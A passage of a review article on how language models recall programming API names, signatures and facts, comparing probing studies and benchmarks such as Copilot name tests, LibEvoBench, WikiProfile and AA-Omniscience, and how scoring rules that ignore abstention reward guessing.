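Most tests of language models set k to 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions that answer could still score below a fair answer with factual errors. SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, checks whether a patch makes a project's tests pass. A patch that calls an invented function scores zero, and so does a statement that the model can't solve the problem.

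In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The scores for a penalty of 1 can be calculated from their results.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score with no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

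o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as the other model. Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors persist because developers use such scores to choose models, data and training methods. The comparison shows that the scores favor guessing, but not how much of any model's guessing they cause. Measuring that would require developers to change the scores and observe the effect.

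There is better evidence that rewards can change the behavior. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" during training substantially reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. They tested this on four leading models of early 2026, using a simple technique to reduce hallucination in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the technique lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the rule, the technique improved the scores of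 all four models at every penalty, including zero, where the models chose the better of their two answers instead of declining.

When the rule was stated but the technique was not used, all four models still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. The formula for k assumes that a model estimates p well, but these models acted as if their estimates were too high. Kalai and colleagues also concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. Some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, already penalize wrong answers.

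### Whether such errors are inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination isn't inevitable, although some researchers and journalists have concluded from results of this kind that language models will always hallucinate. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. In its announcement of the 2025 paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100% but says that models can abstain. In the worked example, a model could avoid errors on the unseen defaults by declining to answer the 20% of questions that concern them, but recognizing those questions is difficult.

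Later theoretical work has also narrowed what the original result covers. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim that it does so at about the rate of the missing mass, and strengthens the first. It also shows that the bound depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen facts are equally likely to come up. Without that assumption, the error term grows in proportion to the size of the training text and can make the bound uninformative. The assumption is doubtful for software, where users will ask about a new release's main function far more often than about an obscure option.

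*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a separate impossibility proof, which it describes as different in kind from Kalai and Vempala's rather than stronger or weaker. It also cites a result by Karbasi and colleagues that a program can't learn to detect hallucinations from correct examples alone, but that detection becomes possible once experts supply labeled false ones. For API names, a complete index makes false examples easy to label, because any name missing from it doesn't exist in that version.

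## Probing models for the names of programming interfaces

Names are the easiest API facts to test automatically, because a program can check them against a library's index. Researchers studying what models store about software therefore started with names. They used tests called probes, which, like LAMA, give a model short, uniform questions, usually a gap to fill or a line to finish.

### Java names from GitHub Copilot

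Huang and colleagues reported that CodeBERT, after extra training, named Java types in Stack Overflow code with an average accuracy of 0.91, compared with 0.87 and 0.71 for two lookup tools. To find out what a model had stored in pre-training alone, they used GitHub Copilot, which they describe as a model with 175 billion parameters.

One study tested Copilot on 1,440 methods from six Java libraries: the Android SDK, the JDK, GWT, Hibernate, Joda Time and XStream. The methods contain 8,258 pairs of a short name and its fully qualified name. Each prompt gave Copilot the code of one method and an unfinished comment to complete, such as `the fully qualified name of "File" is`. Copilot worked only inside a code editor, so nine students pressed Tab for each of about 383,000 prompts, which took 1,512 hours. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true name exactly.

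The prompts came in five settings, which differ in how many completed examples Copilot saw first.

| Examples in the prompt | All names | Names used 10,000 times or more | Names used fewer than 10 times | Names with 8 to 10 parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.07% | 99.42% | 11.51% | 3.08% |
| One name that is not in the code | 50.26% | 99.71% | 10.72% | 1.40% |
| One name from the same code | 65.72% | 99.52% | 48.49% | 43.19% |
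| Several names from the same code | 76.40% | 99.42% | 61.04% | 59.33% |
| All the other names in the code | 79.34% | 99.62% | 64.27% | 63.25% |

With no examples, Copilot got almost every very common name right, but only about one in nine of the names used fewer than ten times. These rare names made up 30% of the sample. The counts come from the six libraries' own source code, which is only a stand-in for Copilot's training data. CloudAPIBench, a later test of generated code, uses the same limit of ten for low-frequency APIs.

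Long names were also hard. Without examples, Copilot correctly produced 76.59% of names with two to four parts, such as `java.util.Date`, and almost none with eight or more. Long names are probably also rarer, and Huang and colleagues report the effects of length and rarity separately, so it is hard to tell how much length matters by itself.

When several classes share a short name, Copilot tends to choose the most common one. Asked about `Date` without any code, it always answered `java.util.Date`. When the prompt included code that works with an SQL database, it answered `java.sql.Date`. It had evidently stored both names, and the more common one is the best guess without context. Copilot also made mistakes when there was only one candidate. It sometimes placed GWT's `Cookies` class in `com.google.gwt.http.client` instead of `com.google.gwt.user.client`.

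### What the examples give away

Huang and colleagues conclude that Copilot stores rich knowledge of full names, which examples help it recall. But much of the gain may come from examples that contain part of the answer. The example from outside the code, which said that the full name of `Object` is `java.lang.Object`, could only show the form the answer should take, and it raised accuracy by 0.19 points. One example from the same code raised it by another 15 points overall, and by 38 points for rare names. The outside example isn't a perfect control, because Huang and colleagues suspect that it also misled Copilot into giving names unrelated to the code.

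A class's full name consists mostly of its package, and classes that appear together often share a package. If the prompt states that `Window` is `com.google.gwt.user.client.Window`, a model can get `Cookies` right by copying the package, even if it has never encountered that class. The results for long names fit this explanation, since a long package is about as easy to copy as a short one. Accuracy on names with eight to ten parts rose from 1.40% to 43.19% when the example came from the same code.

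Copying from the examples can't explain all of Copilot's gain. Some prompts gave a variable, such as `br`, and asked for its type, `java.io.BufferedReader`, so Copilot had to supply the class name as well as the package. When the examples came from several packages, it also had to choose among them. Huang and colleagues compared Copilot only with CodeBERT. Comparing it with a rule that always copied the package from the nearest example would have shown how much of the gain needs no knowledge. For rare names, the 11.51% without examples probably understates what Copilot had stored, since some of its errors were failures to understand the task, and the 64.27% with all the other names given probably overstates it. The data don't show where between these figures the true value lies.

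Huang and colleagues also removed the code from the prompts. Copilot still got 72.52% right when the prompts included all the other names, which they think suggests that it has memorized many names. But these prompts still listed the neighboring packages. With neither code nor examples, accuracy was 40%.

Copilot helps someone complete a partial list of imports whether it recalls a package or copies it. But a person asking about one unfamiliar class has no examples to provide, so the first row of the table is the better guide to what they can expect.

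### Test answers in the training data

Copilot did much better on 496 code fragments from Stack Overflow, reaching 77% accuracy without examples and 89% when given all the other names. CodeBERT scored about 88% with special training and less than 19% without it. Huang and colleagues attribute Copilot's higher score to the fragments mostly using common APIs.

Another possible reason is that Copilot had already seen the answers. Most of the fragments came from StatType-SO, a test set that has been public on GitHub, with its answers, since 2017. In *Unmasking the Genuine Type Inference Capabilities of LLMs for Java Code Snippets*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched the published training data of StarCoder2, an open code model, and found the whole set there. Copilot also learned from public GitHub code, so its training data probably included the set too.

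Dong and colleagues then used a program to generate 300 new snippets from the same six libraries and asked several models to add the missing import statements. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, supplied 95% of the expected names on the old set and 45% on the new one. The researchers also counted how many source files on GitHub mention each name.

| GitHub files that mention the name | GPT-4o, Stack Overflow set | GPT-4o, new set | SnR (lookup tool), new set |
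| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 100 | 22% | 10% | 74% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 77% | 39% | 89% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 95% | 58% | 93% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 98% | 89% | 93% |
| 100,000 or more | 99% | 95% | 88% |

Leaked answers can explain only part of the 50-point drop, because the new set also contains far more rare names. Names mentioned in fewer than 100 files make up 37% of the new set and 2% of the old one. Reweighting the results to give both sets the same mix of common and rare names shows that this difference accounts for 30 to 35 points. The remaining 15 to 20 could come from leaked answers or from odd generated code, which may, for example, name a variable `pantsuits`.

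A second experiment suggests that the models had partly memorized the old snippets from their training data. Dong and colleagues rewrote the snippets in both sets without changing what the code does. On the old set, a combination of changes lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by up to 30% and that of StarCoder2 by 16.8%. The same changes had no consistent effect on the new set. StarCoder2 still scored only 82% on the old set, even though its training data included every answer.

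Without learning from examples, SnR works out which methods a snippet calls and searches an index of libraries for types that fit. If a snippet calls `Logger.getLogger` with a string, for instance, SnR can rule out `org.slf4j.Logger`, which has no such method. GPT-4o was better on the most common names, but SnR found seven times as many of the rarest ones. SnR needs an index of the right libraries, a dependence that Huang and colleagues wanted to remove.

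### Gaps in Python names

One way to test whether a model is guessing is to ask about names it can't have stored. Zhuo, Du and colleagues (2023) could do this in *Pop Quiz! Do Pre-trained Code Models Possess Knowledge of Correct API Names?* because they knew what some of their models had been trained on. They collected 79,754 Python API names from 8,294 libraries, all of which appear in CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code used to train several models. Each question hides one token of a name. In `numpy.linalg.multi_dot`, for example, the model may have to supply `lin` in front of `alg`. The same name also appears as an import statement, `from numpy.linalg import multi_dot`, with the same token hidden. There are 289,585 questions of each kind.

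| Model | First guess correct, calls | First guess correct, imports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeBERT with extra Python pre-training | 29.4% | 29.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 25.9% | 30.8% |
| CodeBERT | 23.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (1,000 questions of each kind) | 16.0% | 20.3% |
| PLBART, six versions | 1.7% to 4.8% | 2.6% to 5.7% |

Nine of the ten models did better on imports than on calls, although the hidden token is the same in both. This is further evidence that a model stores a name as a tendency to continue particular kinds of text. Scores rose a lot with more guesses, and the best model had the right token among its top twenty guesses 64% of the time. The result for GPT-3.5 is probably a poor measure of its knowledge, because its developers did not train it to fill gaps and Zhuo and colleagues had to explain the task in the prompt.

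Three of the models had trained on a known part of CodeSearchNet, so Zhuo and colleagues could separate the APIs those models had seen from APIs in libraries absent from that part. CodeBERT's first guess was right for 24.0% of seen calls and 21.5% of unseen ones, and for 26.5% of seen imports and 20.5% of unseen ones. The gap was larger for GraphCodeBERT, especially on imports, where its first guess was right for 31.0% of seen ones and 22.4% of unseen ones.

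This is a problem for anyone using the probe to measure stored facts, though Zhuo and colleagues praise it as an impressive ability to generalize to new APIs. If the seen and unseen names are equally hard to guess, memory of the particular API added only about 2 points to CodeBERT's score on calls and 6 points on imports, and the rest of its score did not depend on having seen the API.

Python names have a limited vocabulary, which makes them easy to guess. Of the 1,288 distinct tokens that were answers for the unseen APIs, 1,257 were also answers for the seen ones. The visible part of a name also often reveals the hidden part. When `ar` is hidden in `np.arccos(`, and `np` is defined as an abbreviation for `numpy`, GraphCodeBERT assigns `ar` a probability of 94%. If the code instead abbreviates `numpy` as `simplejson`, the name of an unrelated library, the probability falls to 28%, but `ar`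 is still the model's top prediction. Across all the questions with abbreviations, the best of the CodeBERT models gave about a sixth fewer correct answers when the abbreviations were replaced with unrelated ones.

These scores measure an ability that is useful to programmers, because a model that guesses names from their parts will often be right. But the probe, like LAMA, gives no credit for declining to answer.

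### Correct answers that count as wrong

Strict matching can underestimate what a model can recall. In the Copilot study, Copilot sometimes gave `[Ljava.lang.String;`, Java's internal name for an array of strings, instead of `String[]`. For `ClassGenerator`, it gave only the package, `org.apache.xalan.xsltc.compiler`, and supplied the rest when someone pressed Tab again. Sometimes it returned nothing until someone added a colon or a few spaces to the prompt. Huang and colleagues counted all of these as errors and don't say how common they were.

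El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how much this kind of scoring hides. They used 19,137 general knowledge questions and open models, not API names. Their method lets the model produce only answers from a fixed list:

1. A program collects possible answers to the question, each in one standard spelling. For a question about a building's material, these are all the materials in the database.
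2. It arranges them in a tree, in which each branch is a sequence of tokens that spells an answer.
3. At each step, the model chooses the most suitable token among those that continue a branch, and it can't choose any other.

The model's weights don't change, and every answer has a spelling that the scoring program recognizes. The scores here are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the expected answers that it gave.

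| Answers the model can give | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anything | 32.3% | 20.8% |
| Any of 3.6 million known names | 35.8% | 29.1% |
| Only names that fit the type of question | 46.0% | 33.0% |

El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests underestimate what models know, but their comparison shows that the list itself also helps. For the larger model, the full list of names added only 3.5 of the 13.7 points, and narrowing the list to suit the question added the rest. For example, when asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, the larger model answered "marble" when it could say anything, and "Tuckahoe marble", the expected answer, when it had to choose from the list. It may not have been able to produce the more specific answer alone. The first row therefore probably understates the model's stored knowledge, and the last row probably overstates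 it.

API names need strict matching more than general knowledge does, because an almost correct name will make a program fail. For a function called `PassThrough`, two of the models in Zhuo and colleagues' test preferred `pass` to `Pass`. Python treats these as different names, so the call would fail. However, an API can have more than one correct name. Since version 2.0, NumPy has accepted `numpy.acos` as well as `numpy.arccos`, and a test that accepts only one will mark the other wrong. Restricting a model's answers to the names in a library's index would avoid both problems and prevent it from inventing functions. The model could still choose the wrong function, and a forced choice would hide cases in which the right answer is that no such function exists.

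A probe can also fail because the model doesn't follow the instructions. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tests models on 67 functions and classes from cyclopts, a Python library, using a version newer than the models' training data. In one test, the models had to complete a call so that it set only one specified parameter, such as the second. A control test showed that none of the three model sizes could do this reliably, so the researchers did not interpret the scores as evidence of knowledge. They then compared the probability a model gave to the correct parameter name with those it gave to the function's other parameters and four taken from elsewhere. This removes the instruction, but like any multiple-choice test it makes guessing easier.

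### Names recalled by the models of 2026

The Copilot results date from 2022, and the newest model in the Python study was available in 2023. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tests much newer models, up to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. It covers PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, which are Python libraries for numerical work and machine learning. In one task, the model gets a module and a description of a function with the name removed, and must supply the name. For `os.makedirs`, it would get the module `os` and a sentence about creating a directory along with its missing parents. The models had to answer without using tools or reasoning first.

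Cipollone and colleagues separate functions that stayed the same in every version they tracked from those that developers added, removed or modified. These are the results for PyTorch, where the difference between the two groups is greatest.

| Model | Correct, unchanged functions | Correct, changed functions | Name not found in any tracked version, changed functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 84.3% | 6.7% |
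| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7% | 79.8% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.4% | 63.7% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 80.2% | 50.3% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 59.8% | 31.9% | 52.9% |

Most of the answers counted in the last column are invented names. For changed functions, the smallest model invented more names than it got right, while GPT-5.5 invented a name in about one in 15 questions. On NumPy, GPT-5.5 invented a name only 1.5% of the time. Most of its other errors were real functions that didn't match the description, so checking names against an index can't catch them.

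These scores are far above those of 2022 and 2023, but the tasks differ. Copilot had to supply the package for a given short name, whereas these models had to supply the short name for a given package. The test also covers only functions with usable descriptions, which are 43% to 50% of each library's public functions, and the three libraries are among the most heavily used in Python. Copilot's results on common names would be a fairer comparison than its overall average, because this test includes nothing like the names Copilot had hardly ever seen.

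Recall and inference remain hard to separate. Three of the models scored higher on the PyTorch questions when Cipollone and colleagues let them reason before answering. Reasoning may help a model recall a stored fact, or it may help the model work out what a function would probably be called.

### Arguments, defaults and behavior

*NovelAPIBench* (2026), a test of how a code model learns new APIs, divides the knowledge of each API into its name, its parameters with their types and defaults, examples of its use, and an explanation of how it works. A name probe tests only the name and does not show which versions the answer applies to.

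Another task from Cipollone and colleagues suggests that a model's recall of function names is a poor guide to its recall of their signatures. The model receives a function's full name and a library version, and must write the signature from memory. The score is again F1, this time over the parameters. GPT-5.5 got 89.3% of names right from descriptions for SciPy functions that never changed and 87.7% for functions that did, while its signature score fell from 99.0% to 80.1%. The two scores are not on quite the same scale, so the sizes of the differences mean little. But a name probe alone would have suggested that GPT-5.5 knew the changed functions almost as well as the unchanged ones.

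The high score for unchanged signatures fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding about the direction of recall, because the signature task and manuals both start with the function's name.

Cipollone and colleagues point out that strict matching can also count valid parameters as unknown, because some Python functions accept extra arguments that their signatures don't list. Parameters counted as unknown made up 16.2% of those GPT-5.5 listed for changed SciPy functions. The study counts a parameter as correct if it belongs to the signature, so a model that lists `exist_ok` with the wrong default would apparently still get credit.

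Neither task tests whether a model knows how an interface behaves. A model could reproduce the name and signature of `os.makedirs` correctly and still tell a Python 3.7 user that the `mode` argument works as it did in Python 3.6.

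## Factual questions answered without tools

A plain question can cover anything in a manual entry, including the errors, defaults and version history that tests of names leave out, but the results are harder to interpret. A model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact and couldn't recall it. The percentage of correct answers doesn't show which, and it also treats a wrong answer the same as declining to answer. WikiProfile, a test built on Wikipedia, separates missing facts from facts that a model can't recall. AA-Omniscience, whose questions come partly from software documentation, separates wrong answers from withheld ones.

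### Stored facts that a model can't recall

Calderon and colleagues devised their definitions of encoding and recall for a test called WikiProfile. It has 2,150 facts, each linking two things that a Wikipedia article mentions one after the other. In their example, according to the article on the rock band Oasis, the band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

Each fact comes with ten questions. Two test encoding by giving the model the article up to the words "the Boardwalk club". Four test recall by asking, without the article, where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, each in two wordings. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions, with three wrong options each.

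Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the work of building the test. It took 10,000 Wikipedia pages and selected names, dates and places that the preceding text didn't give away, that would not change over time, and that were the only answer that fitted. It then wrote the questions and checked them with Google Search. The researchers dropped a fact if any question about it had more than one possible answer. They checked the remaining facts by hand and removed fewer than 2% of them.

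Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI each question eight times, both with and without thinking, which is intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the roughly 4.5 million responses, and in a check, GPT-5 gave the same grade in 98.2% of cases. These are the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Not encoded |
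| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.2% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 2.0% |

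GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 had encoded but failed to recall 34% of all the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. With thinking, these figures fell to 12% and 11%. Most of the strongest models' errors therefore concerned facts they had encoded.

Making a model larger helped with storage more than with recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had neither encoded nor could work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, the share that it had encoded but couldn't recall even with thinking rose from 13% to about a third and stayed there. GPT-4.1 recalled more facts without thinking than the newer GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, possibly because OpenAI trained the later models to think before answering and the test turned thinking off.

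The definitions widen the measured gap between encoding and recall, because a model has to pass only one of the two encoding tasks but all four recall questions. Of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it could recall 83% when the questions followed the order of the article, 74% when they reversed it, and 65% when it had to do both. Someone who asks a single question will therefore see a smaller gap. The article text may also help the model infer a fact that it hasn't stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude such facts. Even in the easier direction, GPT-5 failed to recall about one encoded fact in six, so the scoring doesn't explain the whole gap.

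### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. For GPT-5, the results without thinking were:

| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts encoded | 98.4% | 90.7% |
| Encoded facts recalled | 77.8% | 52.9% |

Multiplying the rows shows that GPT-5 directly recalled about 77% of all facts from the popular pages and 48% from the obscure ones. Most of this difference comes from recall. Kandpal and colleagues had found that models answer questions about rare facts badly, but they counted only right answers, so they couldn't tell whether the models lacked the facts or couldn't retrieve them. For recent large models and Wikipedia facts, the problem seems to be mainly retrieval. Page views are only a rough measure of rarity, though, because they count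 readers, not the training documents that state a fact.

Reversed questions were harder for 12 of the 13 models. Probably because real text states many facts in both directions, the gap was much smaller than for the invented people in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, whom models could almost never identify from their attributes. In the multiple-choice versions, however, reversed questions were easier than the others or about equally hard for all 13 models. GPT-5 chose the right option for 90.7% of the reversed questions and 86.0% of the others. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in one.

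That conclusion is reasonable, though a model can also pick the right option by ruling out the wrong ones. Guessing is unlikely to explain the result, because a model choosing at random among four options would get more than half of eight attempts right only about 3% of the time. If the result carries over to software, a model given a description will be better at choosing the right function from a list than at naming it unaided.

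Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, which suggests that a programmer who gets a wrong answer will gain little by rephrasing the question. This is consistent with the finding that varied wording in the training text makes facts easier to recall, since only the question changed in these comparisons.

### What thinking adds

Thinking helped models designed for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, including 64% for GPT-5 and 58% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1, which isn't designed for thinking, recovered 34% when prompted to reason step by step.

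Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall of encoded facts by 26 points for the least-viewed pages and 16 points for the most-viewed, cutting the gap between them from 25 points to 14.5. It also cut the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

Thinking may help the model recall a stored fact, much as going over related memories can help someone remember a name, or it may let the model infer the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues favor recall, because thinking led to correct answers for a far larger share of the encoded facts than of the others, for which the success rate was between 5% and 20%. They acknowledge that this evidence is incomplete, since a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. They also argue that these facts require no chain of reasoning, since where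 Oasis first played, for example, doesn't follow from anything else about the band.

The second argument is weaker for software, where a library's conventions often suggest a function's probable name. A model could therefore improve at naming functions by guessing better, and those guesses would fail for functions that break the convention.

Thinking also takes time and computation. Across the strongest models, 10% to 20% of the facts were available only with thinking, and Calderon and colleagues note that it is still hard to tell when a model needs to think. A programmer who asks for a default value and gets an immediate answer can't tell whether the model needed to think to recall it.

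### Why a manual may be harder than Wikipedia

Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because model developers are likely to prioritize it in pre-training, which makes it a good but unrepresentative source of facts that models have encoded. Many websites copy Wikipedia, and other texts repeat much of its content. By contrast, the reference page for an obscure function may be the only text that states its defaults, and models rarely learn facts they have seen only a few times. GitHub Copilot was a much older model, but its 11.51% accuracy on the rarest Java names shows how far results for little-used APIs can fall below those for common ones. The figure of 95% to 98% is probably closer to an upper limit for API facts than to an estimate.

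The selection rules also excluded the kinds of fact that make manuals difficult. Each fact had to stay true over time, which would exclude the effect of `mode` in `os.makedirs`, because Python 3.7 changed it. The answer had to be a short name, date or place, which would exclude the rule about when the function raises `FileExistsError`. Conventions make many API facts guessable, so a correct answer about an API may not show recall.

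The gap between encoding and recall is probably at least as large for software, because it widened as the facts became more obscure, and most functions in a large library are obscure. Calderon and colleagues write that their automated method works on other collections of text, so the same test could be built from software manuals. It would show how many of a model's errors about APIs involve facts it has stored but failed to recall, which more thinking might fix, and how many involve facts it never learned.

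### Questions written from documentation

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, released a benchmark in November 2025 that draws on manuals. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including software engineering. The launch announcement, also titled *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025), mentions Python data libraries among the 89 sub-topics.

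A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from first-party documentation and other recognized sources, then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or depended on one particular page. One draft asked what error appears "in the example of super.prop", which only someone looking at that page could answer. The program revised it to "What JavaScript error type is thrown when using the delete operator on super.prop?" The answer is `ReferenceError`. The program also dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

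The models answer without documents or tools. Their instructions tell them to give only the answer, and that admitting they don't know is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers in these four groups, the three metrics are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

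index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy measures how much a model knows. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it didn't get right. The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a model gains from guessing only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

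A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index. In November 2025 that would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models tested, because only three had a positive score. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. But GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly and had an index of about −10.

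Error rates in everyday use will differ from these figures. The developers tried the questions on leading models and kept the set difficult, aiming for questions that only an expert could answer, so models should do better on ordinary questions about popular libraries. But a chatbot without the instruction to decline when unsure may guess more.

### A year of progress

Scores rose quickly over the following year. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the leading results as of December 2026.

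| | November 2025 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Highest accuracy | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Highest index or net score | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Lowest hallucination rate | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon) |

The two columns come from different versions of the test. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy to separate the models, and most models score lower on it than on the original. The real improvement is therefore probably larger than the table shows. However, in August Artificial Analysis (2026) also upgraded the models that grade its tests, which raised scores slightly.

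Training on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis made public doesn't explain the gains. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Of the 21% it didn't get right, about 57% (12/21) were wrong answers and the rest were partial or withheld. Since both scores are rounded, the true share of wrong answers among those questions could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

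The two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate, giving a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions they didn't get right. They were therefore wrong on at most 4% of all questions, which is at most a third of Fable's share. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the next-lowest rate, 8%. It can't hold nearly as much knowledge as the larger models, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

Two successive Google models show the difference between the two abilities more clearly. In March 2026 data from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had nearly the same accuracy (56% and 55%), but the hallucination rate fell from 91% to 50%. That cut wrong answers from 40% to 22% of all questions and raised the index from 16 to 33, with no measurable gain in knowledge on the test.

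A more accurate model can have a higher hallucination rate, and this matters more as models improve. *ArtificialAnalysis benchmarks*, a 2026 discussion on the forum of the Julia programming language, gives an example. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right and the other five wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that gets 10 right, 81 wrong and declines nine has a rate of 90%. Someone choosing a model to replace a manual should care more about the share of its answers that are wrong. For Fable that is at most 13%, or 12 wrong answers for every 79 correct ones.

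This also affects the company's overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the ranking and a low hallucination rate a further 5%. A model that answers 790 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 120 wrong and declines 90 earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.1 for its hallucination rate, or 10.0 in total. If it then correctly answered 50 of the questions it had declined, it would earn 8.4 and 1.25, or about 9.7. Its score would fall although it had become strictly better, because wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

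### Thinking and wrong answers

WikiProfile shows that thinking helps models recall facts, but its grades exclude unattempted questions. The March 2026 data from Artificial Analysis cover several models tested both with and without thinking, and the share of wrong answers can be calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Partial or withheld |
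| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, no thinking | 29.3% | 43.0% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 37.7% | 37.7% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 43.8% | 44.8% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no thinking | 45.2% | 41.7% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 46.4% | 32.9% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no thinking | 45.5% | 49.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 54.0% | 42.4% | 3.6% |

Thinking raised the share of correct answers for all three models, but its effect on how often they answered wrongly or declined to answer varied. Claude Opus 4.6 gained little accuracy but declined more often, so its share of wrong answers fell by 9 percentage points. Moving from medium to extra-high thinking raised GPT-5.2's share of correct answers by 6 points and its share of wrong answers by 7. The longer thinking mostly led GPT-5.2 to attempt questions it had previously declined, and it got a little more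 than half of those wrong.

Someone who can check the answers might prefer the extra-high setting, since it gives the most right ones. Medium is slightly better as a replacement for a manual, because it avoids more wrong answers than it loses right ones. The data don't show why the models differ, but a likely cause is how their developers trained them, since training can reward either searching longer for an answer or admitting failure.

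### Results by programming language

Artificial Analysis also publishes the index for individual programming languages. Dudov, writing for the website AIGazine in early 2026, reported these scores from its chart. They are second-hand and don't cover every model.

| Language | Highest score | Other scores reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python | Claude Opus 4.5, 56 | Gemini 3 Pro, 34; GPT-5.2, 29 |
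| JavaScript | Gemini 3 Pro, 56 | Gemini 3 Flash, 54; Claude Opus 4.5, 50 |
| Go | Claude Opus 4.5, 54 | GPT-5.2, 30; Gemini 3 Pro, 24 |
| Swift | Gemini 3 Pro, 56 | Gemini 3 Flash, 52; GPT-5.2, 44 |
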